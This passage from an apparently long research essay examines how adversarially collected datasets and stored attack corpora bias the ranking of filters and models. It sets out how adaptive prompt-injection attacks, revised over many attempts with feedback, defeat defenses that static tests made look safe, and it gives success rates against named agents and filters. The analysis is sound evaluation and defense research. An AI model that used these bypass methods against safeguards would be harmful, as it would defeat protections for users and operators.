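|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | No model | 91.3% | 92.6% |
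| MNLI | No model | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa is the better model on both ordinary tests, but on ANLI each model scores lower than the other on the rounds collected against it. BERT's zero in round 1 is by design, because workers in that round had to fool that exact model. The RoBERTa in the table is not one of the copies that workers faced. Those copies had trained on additional data and scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. So a copy with different training was also at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. RoBERTa's deficit of 3.5 points in round 2 could be partly luck, since that round has only 1,000 questions. Its deficit of 6.7 points in round 3 is harder to attribute to luck.

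The disadvantage may persist even after training on ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, on the same data, including ANLI's training examples. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points in round 1, but trailed it by 2 points in round 2 and 4 points in round 3.

When Phang and colleagues tested their own models on ANLI, RoBERTa again scored markedly below chance on rounds 2 and 3. Most other models were near chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa did better. The pattern was broadly similar on AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions written against three models. Phang and colleagues draw only tentative conclusions from these human-written sets, because the writers had targeted just two of the 18 models tested, but their evidence on filtering is much stronger.

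### Filtering keeps the disputed examples

A model can also get an example "wrong" because the recorded answer is doubtful. MNLI and SNLI store five people's answers for each test example, and the datasets' makers accepted an example only if at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test set, but 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. That is a large drop, given that the acceptance rule keeps agreement from falling below 60%. The decline on SNLI was almost the same. The examples removed in the first round of filtering had agreement of about 90%, whichever model did the filtering.

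In the experiment by Le Bras and colleagues, human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. They acknowledge that filtering may remove examples that are simply easy. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest asking more people about them and testing whether a model can predict how the answers divide.

The same thing can happen in an attack corpus when harmless messages are mislabeled as attacks. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recorded attacks are harmless. A filter that catches 92% of the real attacks and correctly lets the harmless messages through misses about 78 attacks. The 20 harmless messages are also recorded as misses, so they make up about 20% of the corpus collected from this filter. A better filter that catches 98% misses only about 20 attacks, so half of its corpus is harmless. On this second corpus, a flawless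 filter would score 50%, while a useless one that flags everything would score 100%.

Bad labels therefore become a bigger problem as source defenders improve. In ANLI, other people confirmed only about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3, which suggests how common doubtful errors can be. Checking labels by hand is slow, but it matters more for a corpus of misses than for an ordinary dataset.

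### How much of the reshuffling is noise?

Adversarial test sets are still useful despite these results. Sets filtered with one model were also hard for the others, which means they captured difficulties that the models share. Even filtering SNLI with ESIM, an old model, lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points. If every model scores 90% on ordinary tests, a harder test can reveal differences between them.

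Chance would also produce some of the changes in ranking. Phang and colleagues point out that a filter that removes every example the models can solve leaves them guessing. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all models scored between about 35% and 45%. If such a set had 1,000 examples, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Eighteen models spread over 10 points are only 0.6 points apart on average, so a different sample of examples would change many of the ranks.

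The same problem affects current models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 LLMs that grade other models' answers. On one benchmark, their agreement with the reference judgments spans 13.5 points, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbors, so a small difference in score can move a model many places in the ranking. On another benchmark, the same models span 60 points.

A small difference in score can therefore move a model down several places. Even on the unfiltered MNLI test, the top six of the 18 models are within 1.2 points of one another. But noise should move models up about as often as down, and no model rose on the set it was used to filter. The penalty for a source model is therefore real, although the drop in rank exaggerates its importance.

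There is weaker evidence that a source model distorts comparisons among *other* models. Bazinska and colleagues found that their ranking of LLMs did not change when they left out attacks written against the model under test. *RankJudge* (2026) tests LLM judges on conversations written by a model, which is a looser parallel because nobody is attacking that model. It also rebuilt a small part of the test with a different model as the writer. The 19 judges that had written none of the conversations kept almost the same order, so the bias was limited to the writers. The rankings in Phang and colleagues' experiment changed much more, perhaps because their strongest filters left so few examples that any model could solve.

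### Two tests that outlived their source models

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photos that fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photos of 200 kinds of object, removed those that ResNet-50 recognized, and chose clear ones by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photos. They estimate that people recognize about 90% of the objects in the final set.

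A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on these photos. VGG16, an older and generally weaker classifier, scored 2.6%, and ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 6.1%. The best model in the paper, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted results for many models. Those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos all score near chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level of accuracy, scores rise steeply.

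Taori and colleagues found that a single line predicted a model's score from its ordinary accuracy quite well on four other test sets, which no model had filtered. ImageNet-A needed two lines, which meet at the accuracy of its source model, ResNet-50. The choice of source model therefore determines the range of accuracy over which the test is useful for distinguishing models. ImageNet-A scores hardly separate two weak classifiers, and they make small differences between strong ones look large.

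If the source defender is much stronger than every candidate, the candidates may all score close to zero, and the corpus won't show which is best. This complicates the earlier advice to gather attacks against a defender at least as strong as the one under test.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, by rejecting questions that several leading LLMs could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and expert reviewers narrowed these to 2,500.

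When the test came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were partly by design. They attribute the remaining correct answers to inconsistent guessing and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The launch scores are therefore of little use for comparing the models that screened the questions with one another, or with models that took no part in the screening.

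Later models have scored far higher. The screening can't explain progress this large, though it may explain why the first models started near zero. The test is also fairer to today's models, because they weren't available to screen the questions and their scores are far above zero.

### Which comparisons are sound

If the source defender is among the candidates, its score on the attacks it missed shouldn't count. A team can leave that defender out of the ranking, or exclude each candidate's own misses from its score, as Bazinska and colleagues did. Reporting the source defender's score next to the others with a warning is not enough, because readers will compare the numbers anyway.

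Two source defenders can still be compared by testing each on the other's misses. Suppose filters A and B receive the same attacks. A misses a fraction a of them, B misses a fraction b, and a fraction j gets past both. By the earlier formula, A's recall on B's misses is 1 − j/b, and B's recall on A's misses is 1 − j/a.

If A is the better filter, a is smaller than b, so A has the higher recall (unless j is zero, when both score 100%). In the earlier example with overt and disguised attacks, A would catch 83% of B's misses and B would catch 78% of A's, which correctly puts A first. This comparison works only if both filters face the same attacks. If people write new attacks for each filter, as in a contest, they may write more skillful ones against the stronger filter, and its misses will then be harder to catch.

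If the source defender is not a candidate, the ranking is more trustworthy, but a candidate that resembles the source is still at a disadvantage. A fair comparison needs candidates that don't share a base model or detection method with the source. The scores should also be well above the floor and differ by more than chance would explain. Someone should have checked that the entries are attacks. The team also needs to compare false positive rates on harmless messages.

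The corpus's bias makes it suitable for comparing filters that a team might add behind filter A. The second filter needs to catch what A misses, so recall on A's misses is the right measure, at least until attackers adapt to the pair. A team that wants to replace A can't rely on the same measure, because the new filter would also have to catch all the attacks that A now stops.

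## How far does passing an old attack corpus overstate robustness?

A corpus that ranks filters fairly may still not show how often attackers will beat the top-ranked one. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in an old corpus. Its buyers want to know how well it will hold up against people who target it specifically, and those people can use any attack in the corpus as well as new ones they devise.

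Failing such a test therefore reveals more than passing it. A stored attack that gets through exposes a real weakness, as when old LLMail-Inject emails worked on Meta SecAlign. If every stored attack fails, the test shows only that the filter resists those attacks, which were aimed at something else. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, so a critic needs only one working attack.

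Let S be the stored attacks and T everything an attacker could write, including S. Count a task as lost if at least one attack in the set succeeds on it. Then:

share of tasks lost to S ≤ share of tasks lost to T

Replaying S gives a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do, but no upper limit. The measured damage also depends on how testers count successes. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 of 100 tasks, each has an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each input by the best attack against it.

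### Defenses that have already seen the attacks

A filter that memorized a corpus word for word would catch every attack in it and might miss every other attack. Real defenses rarely memorize a whole corpus, but many have trained on the test corpus or on close variants of it. Public datasets also overlap, so a team can train on much of a test corpus without knowing it.

Athalye and colleagues describe a case from image classification involving thermometer encoding, a defense that recodes an image's color values. Its developers trained a model with the encoding on images altered by one attack. The model correctly classified 80% of images altered by that same attack, so the encoding looked like a large improvement. Under a stronger attack with the same limit on changes to the image, its accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for a model with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding.

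### What happened in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers learned this lesson years before chatbots became common. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten methods for detecting altered images. Their first test used an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists. They argue that any detector should pass this test, and that one that fails it will also fail the harder ones. Six of the ten did much worse on it than their developers had believed.

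Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector, and none of the ten withstood the attack. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector had caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack was aimed at the undefended classifier. When the same method was aimed at the protected classifier, it succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more. The detector had been trained on images altered by this method, so its high score showed only that it recognized attacks aimed at the undefended classifier.

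Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to work even against attackers with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Six failed completely and one partly. Standard attacks search for errors by following the model's gradient, which indicates how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. These seven defenses made the gradient useless but left the errors in place, so a stalled search gave the same results as a model with no errors to find.

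Both defenses that held used adversarial training. Their accuracy on attacked images was 47% and 15%, so "held" means that the attacks did not disprove their developers' claims, one of which was modest.

By 2020, many developers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen such defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them. They concluded that these tests can't be automated, because each defense needs an attack designed for it.

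Together, the three studies retested 32 defenses and found two that held. We can't estimate from this how often published defenses fail, since researchers may pick targets they expect to beat, and a failed attempt makes a less interesting paper. But for these defenses, good results on existing attacks were a poor guide to robustness. Adversarial training still does well in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

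### Static and adaptive tests of prompt-injection defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

A more recent study measures the gap for seven defenses under one setup. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The static test ran five families of stored attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive test ran six automated attacks on 40 cases. The table shows the ASR of the most successful attack of each kind when the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

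| Defense | How it works | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether the text makes a model forget a secret key | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | Text classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around outside text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time and compares its actions | 6.0% | 30.0% |
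| PIGuard | Text classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to ignore planted instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Averaged over the seven defenses, the highest ASR rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, where attacks succeeded less often in general, the average rose by 11.5 points instead of 20.1, but it still roughly doubled, from about 12% to 24%.

Adaptation explains only part of the increase. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because they were already vulnerable, and the ASR rose by 11 points even with no defense. Comparing each average with the undefended agent allows for this. The average defense cut the highest ASR by 53% in the static test and by 27% in the adaptive one. By that measure, the static test made the defenses look about twice as effective as they were.

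The adaptive figures may still be too low. At least one simple stored attack had beaten the undefended agent on each of the 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack beat it on only 57.5%. An attacker who also tried the stored attacks would have done better. The figures are also imprecise, because each case changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The static test would also have misled a team choosing a defense. PIGuard looked far better than Sandwiching, with a highest ASR of 5.7% compared with 25.5%, but it did much worse under adaptive attack. The average ASR across the six adaptive attacks was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defense.

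*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also found the largest increases in attack success where the non-adaptive attack had rarely succeeded. This is partly because a low rate has more room to rise. Still, it means that static scores are often least informative for the defenses that score best.

### Replaying attacks from real websites

The stored attacks in AgentDojo are templates that researchers wrote. Attacks from real websites can understate the danger even more, though they might make a better static test. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had visited. They tried the original injections on 1,024 tasks with seven models. When an injection failed, an automated attacker revised it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all.

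| Agent's model | ASR of original injections | ASR within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The replay made all seven models look safe and ranked some of them in the wrong order. Only 6 of the 1,024 original injections worked on Kimi K2, compared with 21 on Sonnet 5, but Kimi K2 was about three times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 once the attacker could adapt.

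The originals may be unusually weak because of how the company found them. Its agent picked out suspicious pages with a classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, so the collection lacks attacks that both missed. But someone who plants text on a website may never learn why it failed, so an attacker who gets 64 attempts with detailed feedback is well equipped, perhaps with a copy of the agent to practice on. The actual risk probably lies between the two columns and depends on who is attacking.

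Chen and colleagues also trained a detector on part of their collection and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but reduced the ASR within 64 attempts only from 93.6% to 84.2%. Repeated attempts alone can explain much of this gap. If each new attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in 64 would be 1 − 0.945⁶⁴, or about 97%. Recall on single attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a filter will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

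### Attempts, feedback and the choice of target

An adaptive attacker has advantages over a stored corpus because it gets more attempts, learns from each one, and targets the defender being tested. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested these advantages separately. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one LLM attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender does not.

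In 945 contests between three attacking and three defending models, the attack success rate was 0% to 1% when only the first round counted. Over 15 rounds, it was 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was still rising at the end. Like stored attacks, first-round attacks use no feedback from the defender, although the attacker does write them for the scenario.

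In three scenarios, the researchers also let the attacker make 15 attempts without seeing its earlier attempts or the replies. It succeeded in none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see them, so extra attempts were of little use here without feedback.

To measure the effect of the target, Jain and colleagues stored the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times on each model. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% on the other two. Both rates come from static tests of the same inputs, so the difference comes from adaptation to the original model and selection of the attacks that beat it. The 11.8% mostly reflects attacks developed against a weaker model, since 38 of the 62 sequences came from contests against Gemini.

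Fifteen rounds may also be too few. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), automated attackers had 500 rounds against each defense. Among defenses that relied on the model's own behavior, the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a 200-round test would have passed them.

### PromptArmor and other defenses that held

Some defenses do well even in adaptive tests. PromptArmor, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses an ordinary LLM to find and delete planted instructions before the agent reads the text. With GPT-4.1 as both the filter and the agent, it reduced the ASR on AgentDojo's stored attacks from 54.5% to zero. PromptArmor needs no special training on attacks, and a test suggested that GPT-4.1 hadn't simply memorized the benchmark.

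The developers then ran an automated search that creates new attack templates and keeps those that work best. They ran it once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, and tested the five best templates from each run:

| Templates developed against | ASR with no defense | ASR with PromptArmor | Share that PromptArmor failed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 70.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
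| Agent with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The ASR was only 0.3%, but the other figures suggest that the search adapted poorly. The templates developed against PromptArmor were easier for it to detect than those developed without it, and only about half as effective on an undefended agent. A search that learns from successful attacks has little to learn from when almost none succeed. The developers also used only one search method and a handful of general templates, whereas He and colleagues used six methods and ran a new search for each case.

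The test shows that one automated method didn't find a way past PromptArmor. Because Tramèr and colleagues beat thirteen defenses, a developer's own adaptive test is only moderate evidence of robustness, though it's better evidence than replaying old attacks. The result isn't evidence that PromptArmor is weak.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for Progent, a defense that restricts what an agent may do with its tools. The attack success rate was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for one designed with Progent in mind. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so the success rate for a capable attacker is at least 4.2%. Progent may well be strong, but the new attack was a single handmade template, weaker than the standard one, and was unlikely to reveal a weakness.

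Papers also use "adaptive" for quite different tests. PIGuard's highest ASR was 50% in He and colleagues' study, but *CausalArmor* (2026) reports 5.6% for it with another agent, compared with 88.9% for no defense. That attacker could read the conversation and tailor the planted text to it, which is different from searching for text that PIGuard misses. PIGuard's low rate also came with a drop in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% to 55%.

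A simple output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* may be the most convincing success. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. It checks what the chatbot is about to reveal, so it doesn't need to recognize the attack. This check is easiest when the secret is known in advance, as in a password game, and harder when the damage is an unwanted action.

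### Stored attacks as a regression test

A stored attack corpus works well as a regression test, which checks that a change to software hasn't brought back an old fault. If a filter caught an attack last month and misses the same attack after an update, the cause must be the filter, its settings or chance. Such a test would have exposed the hate-speech detector's drop in recall when the version of GPT-4 behind it changed.

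*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) proposes something similar for new defenses. Graph neural networks classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker can mislead them by adding or removing links. The researchers surveyed 49 published defenses and chose seven, mostly highly cited ones, before running any experiments. Under adaptive attacks, the defenses' robustness scores were about 40% lower on average than under attacks made for an undefended network. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network in some settings.

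The researchers published the altered networks as a "unit test" that any robust defense should pass before its developers try an adaptive attack. If one stored network eliminates a defense's advantage, its developers can skip the adaptive attack. This saves work, since the researchers took half an hour to develop a first successful attack on one defense and three days on another.

But the stored networks missed the worst failure in the study. SVD-GCN is a defense that simplifies the network before classifying it. The researchers scored robustness on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a model that ignores the links. The table shows the lowest score for attacks on a trained model and for attacks on its training data:

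| Model and attacks | Trained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, all attacks in the collection | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN, attacks made for the other models | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| SVD-GCN, attacks made for SVD-GCN | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Against attacks made for other models, SVD-GCN was slightly more robust than an undefended model. Attacks made for SVD-GCN removed almost all of its advantage over a model that ignores the links. Those attacks did little harm to the other models, so a collection built without SVD-GCN in mind was unlikely to contain anything like them. Adding them to the collection helps test defenses that resemble SVD-GCN, but the next unusual defense may have a weakness that the collection doesn't cover.

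Chance also affects these tests when the defender is an LLM. If an old attack fails once after an update, the developers may have fixed the weakness or just been lucky, so they need to run it several times.

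## Does training on attacks against one model help another?

A corpus that makes a poor test can still be good training data if its attacks contain patterns that recur elsewhere. The best-controlled evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have compared several source models on the same task.

### Three models, three sets of questions

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used three models of increasing strength: BiDAF (an older design), BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions that people wrote about short passages with no model present. Each answer is a phrase in the passage. For each model, crowdworkers then wrote questions until they had 12,000 that it got wrong, with 10,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing. The three sets together are called AdversarialQA. Workers beat BiDAF with 59% of their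 questions, BERT with 47% and RoBERTa with 44%.

The researchers scored answers in two ways. *Exact match* requires the recorded answer word for word. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Here precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the recorded answer, recall is the share of the recorded answer's words that the model gives, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If the recorded answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so:

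F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match would give this answer zero. A question counted as beating the model if the model's F1 was 40% or lower.

Each source model scored 0% exact match on its own set by design. The researchers then trained ten new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. On their source model's set, the new copies of BERT averaged 19.7%, those of RoBERTa 15.7% and those of BiDAF 10.7%. BERT gets about 75% of ordinary SQuAD questions exactly right, so a new seed alone closed about a quarter of the gap between zero and its ordinary score. Kaushik and colleagues' data gave a similar estimate of a little under a third. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for judging what a model has learned from such questions.

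### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

To test the sets as training data, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. They compared the results with training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
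|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written against RoBERTa raised RoBERTa's score on such questions by 18.9 points. Training on questions written against BiDAF raised it by 17.8 points, although BiDAF is a far weaker model. The 1.1-point difference is within the usual variation between training runs. BERT scored slightly higher on the questions written against RoBERTa after training on BiDAF's set (42.5) than after training on RoBERTa's (41.2).

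This differs from the contest results, in which attacks that had beaten a weak model almost never beat a strong one. After ordinary training, RoBERTa could already answer many of the questions collected against BiDAF, but it still learned from them. Attacks that are useless for testing a strong defender may therefore be worth keeping as training data for it.

But the model being trained has to be capable of learning from the attacks, and BiDAF wasn't. After training on the attacks gathered against it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on other questions from that set, compared with 15.7 after ordinary training. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 54.3 to 20.9. A very small filter might fail the same way.

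Training on adversarial questions also made RoBERTa worse at ordinary ones, especially when the adversarial questions had been written against a stronger model. Its score fell 2.8 points after training on the set written against BiDAF and 10.7 points after training on the set written against RoBERTa itself. One likely reason is that the harder sets contain few easy questions. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF.

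Faulty questions may also contribute. Other people could not confirm the answers to 12% of the validation and test questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those against BERT and 17% of those against RoBERTa. The researchers removed these questions from the validation and test data but didn't check the training questions in the same way.

Adding ordinary questions to the training data removed the drop in scores on ordinary questions. When RoBERTa trained on all of SQuAD, about 87,600 questions, plus 10,000 from one of the adversarial sets, it scored 86.5 to 86.7 on ordinary questions, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. On the questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 26.7 after training on SQuAD alone, 42.4 with BiDAF's set added and 45.9 with its own set added. BiDAF's set therefore provided about four fifths of the gain that RoBERTa's own set did. The 3.5-point advantage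 of RoBERTa's own set appeared once the training data included enough ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had overfitted to its own set when it trained on nothing else.

Even after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, BERT and RoBERTa each did worse than the other on the set collected against it. RoBERTa likewise kept some disadvantage on ANLI.

### A randomized experiment with less encouraging results

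Kaushik and colleagues also tested their questions as training data. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on about 11,300 questions of each of the three kinds compared earlier, then tested the models on Bartolo and colleagues' three sets and on 12 outside datasets, which include trivia, news and biomedical questions. The table shows RoBERTa's average F1 scores. "Mixed" means that RoBERTa was also trained on the 23,100 ordinary questions used to train the source models.

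| Training questions | Adversarial sets | Adversarial sets, mixed | Outside sets | Outside sets, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model | 36.8 | 42.2 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| All attempts to fool BERT (sample) | 46.2 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Attempts that fooled BERT | 45.5 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Training on attempts to fool BERT helped RoBERTa on questions written to fool other models, and it hardly mattered whether the attempts had succeeded. On the outside sets, RoBERTa lost 6.5 points when it trained only on successful attempts, but less than 2 when it trained on a sample of all attempts. The sample of all attempts did better than the successful attempts alone on each of the 12 sets. In this experiment, adapting the questions to BERT produced the benefit, and selecting only the successful ones caused most of the damage. Teams that discard failed attacks may therefore be losing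 useful training data.

DROP was the only outside dataset on which training on successful attacks beat training on ordinary questions. Its makers had also used a model, BiDAF, to reject easy questions.

Mixing ordinary data with the successful attempts preserved RoBERTa's performance only on the kind of data in the mix. On new questions from the original collection, RoBERTa scored about 80 whichever set the researchers added, which agrees with Bartolo and colleagues' result on SQuAD. But on the outside sets, it averaged 59.0 after training on the original questions alone, 55.8 with the successful attempts added, and 61.4 with ordinary questions added instead. For a filter, this means that harmless emails in the training data may not prevent false positives on, say, source code.

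RoBERTa's gains on the adversarial sets were also unusually large. BERT gained about 1 point and ELECTRA about 3 from training on the sample of all attempts, and both lost about a point when they trained only on the successful ones.

### Twenty rounds

In both experiments, workers faced models that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* tests whether training data gets better with more rounds of collection and a model that improves between them. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote statements about the same ten paragraphs: one with no model, one against a fixed RoBERTa, and one against a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 over 20 rounds. About 7,000 per group remained after other workers checked the labels.

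The test set had 979 statements, all written with no model present and most of them by the researchers. For the first four rounds, ordinary statements were the best training data. Their benefit soon leveled off, while adversarial statements kept helping. By round 20, a model trained on statements written against the changing RoBERTa was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

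The researchers also trained ALBERT, a model that none of the workers had faced. It scored 69.1% before this training, 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements, 84.6% after training on those written against the fixed model and 85.8% after training on those written against the changing one. ALBERT therefore made 16% fewer errors with the changing-model statements than with the ordinary ones, so more than half of the advantage carried over to a different model.

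However, the benefit didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside tests, models trained on any of the three sets did about as well as the model they had all started from.

### Why the three experiments differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Bartolo and colleagues' most encouraging figures come from questions written against BiDAF, a weak model. When they trained RoBERTa only on questions that had fooled BERT, it lost 7.7 points on ordinary questions. RoBERTa lost a similar amount, 6.5 points, on the outside sets in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, where it was also trained only on questions that had fooled the model they were written against.

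The study of 20 rounds kept the failed attempts, and keeping them proved much less harmful in the randomized experiment. Its models had trained on large ordinary datasets before training on the new statements. It also collected about 700 usable statements per paragraph, whereas the other two experiments had three or four training questions per passage. If adversarial examples are varied and difficult, a model may need many of them to learn what they have in common. The early lead of the ordinary data fits this explanation.

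The experiments also used different tests. All three found gains on material that resembled the adversarial training data, either in its passages or in how people had written it. Elsewhere, the effect was small, absent or negative, apart from a few modest gains with BiDAF's questions. No experiment varied all of these factors, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Repeated rounds against a filter for offensive messages

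A safety filter that learns to flag more attacks can also start to flag more harmless messages. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a BERT classifier trained to recognize offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier labeled safe. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

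The table shows the classifier's F1 for the offensive class, calculated here on whole messages instead of shared words. Every classifier also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Added training data | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages written with no classifier | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
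| Round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Rounds 1–2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Rounds 1–3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The classifiers that workers had to beat in a round score zero on that round by design. For round 3, those were the original classifier and the one trained on rounds 1 and 2. Two other classifiers had no part in selecting the round 3 messages, so they can be compared fairly. The one trained on round 1 scored 32.1. The one trained on all the ordinary messages scored 13.7, although it had three times as much added data as the first. Training on attacks against one version of the filter therefore helped against attacks on a later version.

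Workers also found the retrained classifiers harder to beat. They could score up to five points, with two tries for each, and averaged 4.56 in round 1, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. But when Dinan and colleagues let them write replies in a conversation instead of single messages, the average rose to 2.89 against the classifier trained on all three rounds. Some replies are offensive only because of what came before them, and no earlier round had included such messages.

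Training on the adversarial data increased false alarms on the Wikipedia comments. For every 100 offensive comments, the original classifier caught about 82 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. After three rounds of training on adversarial data, it caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35. When trained on ordinary messages instead, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 18, so the extra false alarms came mainly from the adversarial data. The F1 score fell by only about 5 points, which understates how much more often the filter would have bothered harmless users.

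### Stored attacks as training data against prompt injection

According to *LocalAlign* (2026), most defenses that train a model to resist prompt injection use templates or handmade attacks instead of searching for attacks that are hard for the model to resist. Meta SecAlign, for example, was trained on simulated injections placed at the beginning or end of a text.

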